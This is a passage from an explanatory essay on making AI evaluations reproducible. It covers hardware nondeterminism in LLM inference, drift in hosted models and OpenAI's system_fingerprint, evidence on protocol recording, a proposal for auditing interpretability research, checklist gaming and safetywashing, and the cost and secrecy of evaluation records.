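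Differences this small can affect scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, kept the model and prompts the same and changed only the type and number of chips and the batch size. With the common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because a small early difference can grow over their long answers. The effect on scores is also larger on short tests, such as the 30-problem mathematics competition used in this study, where three changed answers move the score by ten points.

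When Yuan and colleagues did the calculations with 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. That format needs more memory, so they propose storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. A record should therefore include the number format and, where the evaluator controls them, the hardware and batch size. For most purposes, it would be easier to run the test several times and report the spread. Two runs with equal fingerprints should then agree to within that spread, a more realistic standard than identical text.

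### Hosted models that change behind one name

A change to the model itself is harder to handle, because repeating the test doesn't average it out. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A scoring program that removed the marks would have given a much higher figure, so the second drop doesn't show that the model had become worse at programming.

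OpenAI offered these two versions under dated names, so a careful user could tell them apart. Someone who requested "gpt-4" without a date got whichever version was the default at the time. Recording the dated name helps only while OpenAI keeps that version running. Once the company retires it, nobody outside can test the model, even if the record is perfect.

In November 2023 OpenAI added a field called `system_fingerprint` to its replies. In its documentation, OpenAI describes the field as representing the backend configuration, meaning the company's set-up for serving the model. Users could also send a seed with each request. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched, the answers would usually be the same, though OpenAI did not guarantee it.

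Despite its name, this is not a protocol fingerprint, because it doesn't cover the user's prompts, harness or scoring, and outsiders can't recompute it without knowing what went into it. A new value means that something in the set-up has changed, but that could be the weights or a minor piece of software. An unchanged value is useful evidence of stability only if the company updates it whenever something relevant changes, and users have to trust the company to do so. Evaluators can also fingerprint the model itself by asking it test questions at regular intervals.

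### Is there evidence that recording helps?

Machine translation should offer the best evidence, because sacreBLEU has made recording the protocol almost effortless since 2018. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, a review of papers published from 2010 to 2020, found that recent papers increasingly copied scores from earlier ones and compared them with their own without confirming that the data were the same or the scores comparable. It also found that standard scoring tools were still far from widely adopted. The review covers only the first two years or so after sacreBLEU appeared, so it shows only that early uptake was slow. It didn't test whether results with sacreBLEU signatures were easier to reproduce.

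Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 63.5%. He succeeded more often when a paper specified its hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. This fits the idea that recording helps but doesn't prove it, because researchers who write down their settings may also do more careful work. The evidence is also limited because one person made nearly all the attempts and most of the papers are older than today's language models.

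In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist and encouraged authors to share code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters in a year. This before-and-after comparison shows that a conference can change what researchers disclose, but it didn't measure whether more of the results could be reproduced.

The evidence is therefore thin. No one appears to have published an experiment that gave some teams a full protocol record and others an ordinary paper, then compared how close each group came to the original result. Such a trial could use existing benchmarks and would cost far less than most training runs. For now, the strongest support for recording comes from individual cases like the HELM rerun, where the record revealed the cause of a previously unexplained disagreement.

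### A proposal to audit interpretability

Interpretability researchers agree less than benchmark users do about what to record. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with the dispute over networks that combine permutations, and calls for "continuous reviewing" alongside ordinary peer review. Researchers would post failed replications, small corrections and unfinished results on a shared platform at any time after publication. Useful advice from these discussions would become guidelines that anyone could challenge and revise. The platform would also link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn everyone following the claim if an assumption failed.

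The shared protocol format would have three layers. The first is a set of rules in ordinary language, which the community debates and revises. The second translates those rules into a fixed structure with defined terms, tests and measures. The third is a set of programs that check studies written in that structure. If two circuit studies used the format, a program could compare their ablation methods instead of relying on a reader to find them in the text.

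The proposal cites precedents in biology and medicine. The MIAME standard of 2001 lists the minimum information that researchers should publish about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Reviewers use the GRADE framework to rate how certain a body of medical evidence is, based on factors such as bias and inconsistency in the studies. A protocol format for interpretability would resemble MIAME because it would specify what to disclose. Researchers would still need something like GRADE to judge how much to believe a well-documented claim.

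MIAME's history suggests that adopting a disclosure standard may not be enough to make results reproducible, and that journals also have to check that authors follow it. Ioannidis and colleagues (2009), in *Repeatability of Published Microarray Gene Expression Analyses*, tried to repeat analyses from 18 articles that *Nature Genetics* published in 2005 and 2006, several years after the standard appeared. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six and could not reproduce ten. The main obstacle was missing data, followed by incomplete descriptions of how the original researchers had processed it.

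### Passing the checklist

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". Its example is an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. Auditors collect the code, seeds and data, inspect the corrupted prompts, and reproduce the main charts with similar results. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they switch to the logit difference, several of the supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one, so the study's conclusion is wrong even though its results were reproducible.

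The paper's own auditing tool is vulnerable to the same problem. It gives a written explanation of a circuit to a language model, which checks for evidence of ten good practices, such as testing on new data. In a demonstration on an indirect object identification circuit, the explanation passed eight checks and failed two, which concerned random seeds and the handling of ties when removing components. But the language model sees only the description of the work, so a researcher who claims to have run a control experiment could pass the same check as one who ran it properly, and a researcher who knows the list could write the text to match.

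Reuel and colleagues see a similar risk, which they call "safetywashing", with their completeness scores. A company could present a fully documented evaluation as rigorous, although the score measures only documentation. Their tool therefore gives no grades or pass marks, but they admit they can't prevent people from misreading it.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* argues for setting standards now, despite the possible objection that interpretability is too young or moves too fast. It argues that basic methods such as activation patching have lasted, and that organizing a large and varied literature later would be harder. These are good reasons to record which corrupted prompts and measures a study used, since those records will stay useful whichever methods researchers adopt, but the case for fixing pass marks now is weaker because researchers still disagree about which tests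 a good explanation should pass. The platform it proposes also doesn't exist yet, and would depend on unpaid reviewing that currently does little for reviewers' careers.

### Costs, privacy and secrecy

Filling in records takes time, and Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have mostly not adopted earlier forms and checklists. Automatic logging is more likely to last, which is why both their tool and Every Eval Ever use files that harnesses already produce. Good records can also save money by letting people reuse results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their collection would cost about $221,000 at a mid-range model's prices, though the estimate ranges from about $4,000 to $368,000 depending on the assumptions.

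Some records can't be public. A hospital that tests a model on patients' notes can't publish the prompts. A published test also loses its value if developers train on the questions. Scale AI built a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with CAISSI and keeps the data private for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide their prompts and harnesses, and Batzner and colleagues expect some of them to keep leaving out settings for their own models.

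Publishing a hash of a private record keeps the record secret only if its contents are hard to guess. A short list of settings may be too easy to guess, unlike thousands of words of secret questions. If a record has seven settings with ten plausible values each, there are ten million possible records, and an ordinary computer can find the right one within minutes by hashing them all. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the record before hashing it. It can then give both to an auditor, who can confirm that they produce the published hash without revealing the protocol to competitors. Everyone else still has to trust the auditor's judgement of whether the protocol was fair.
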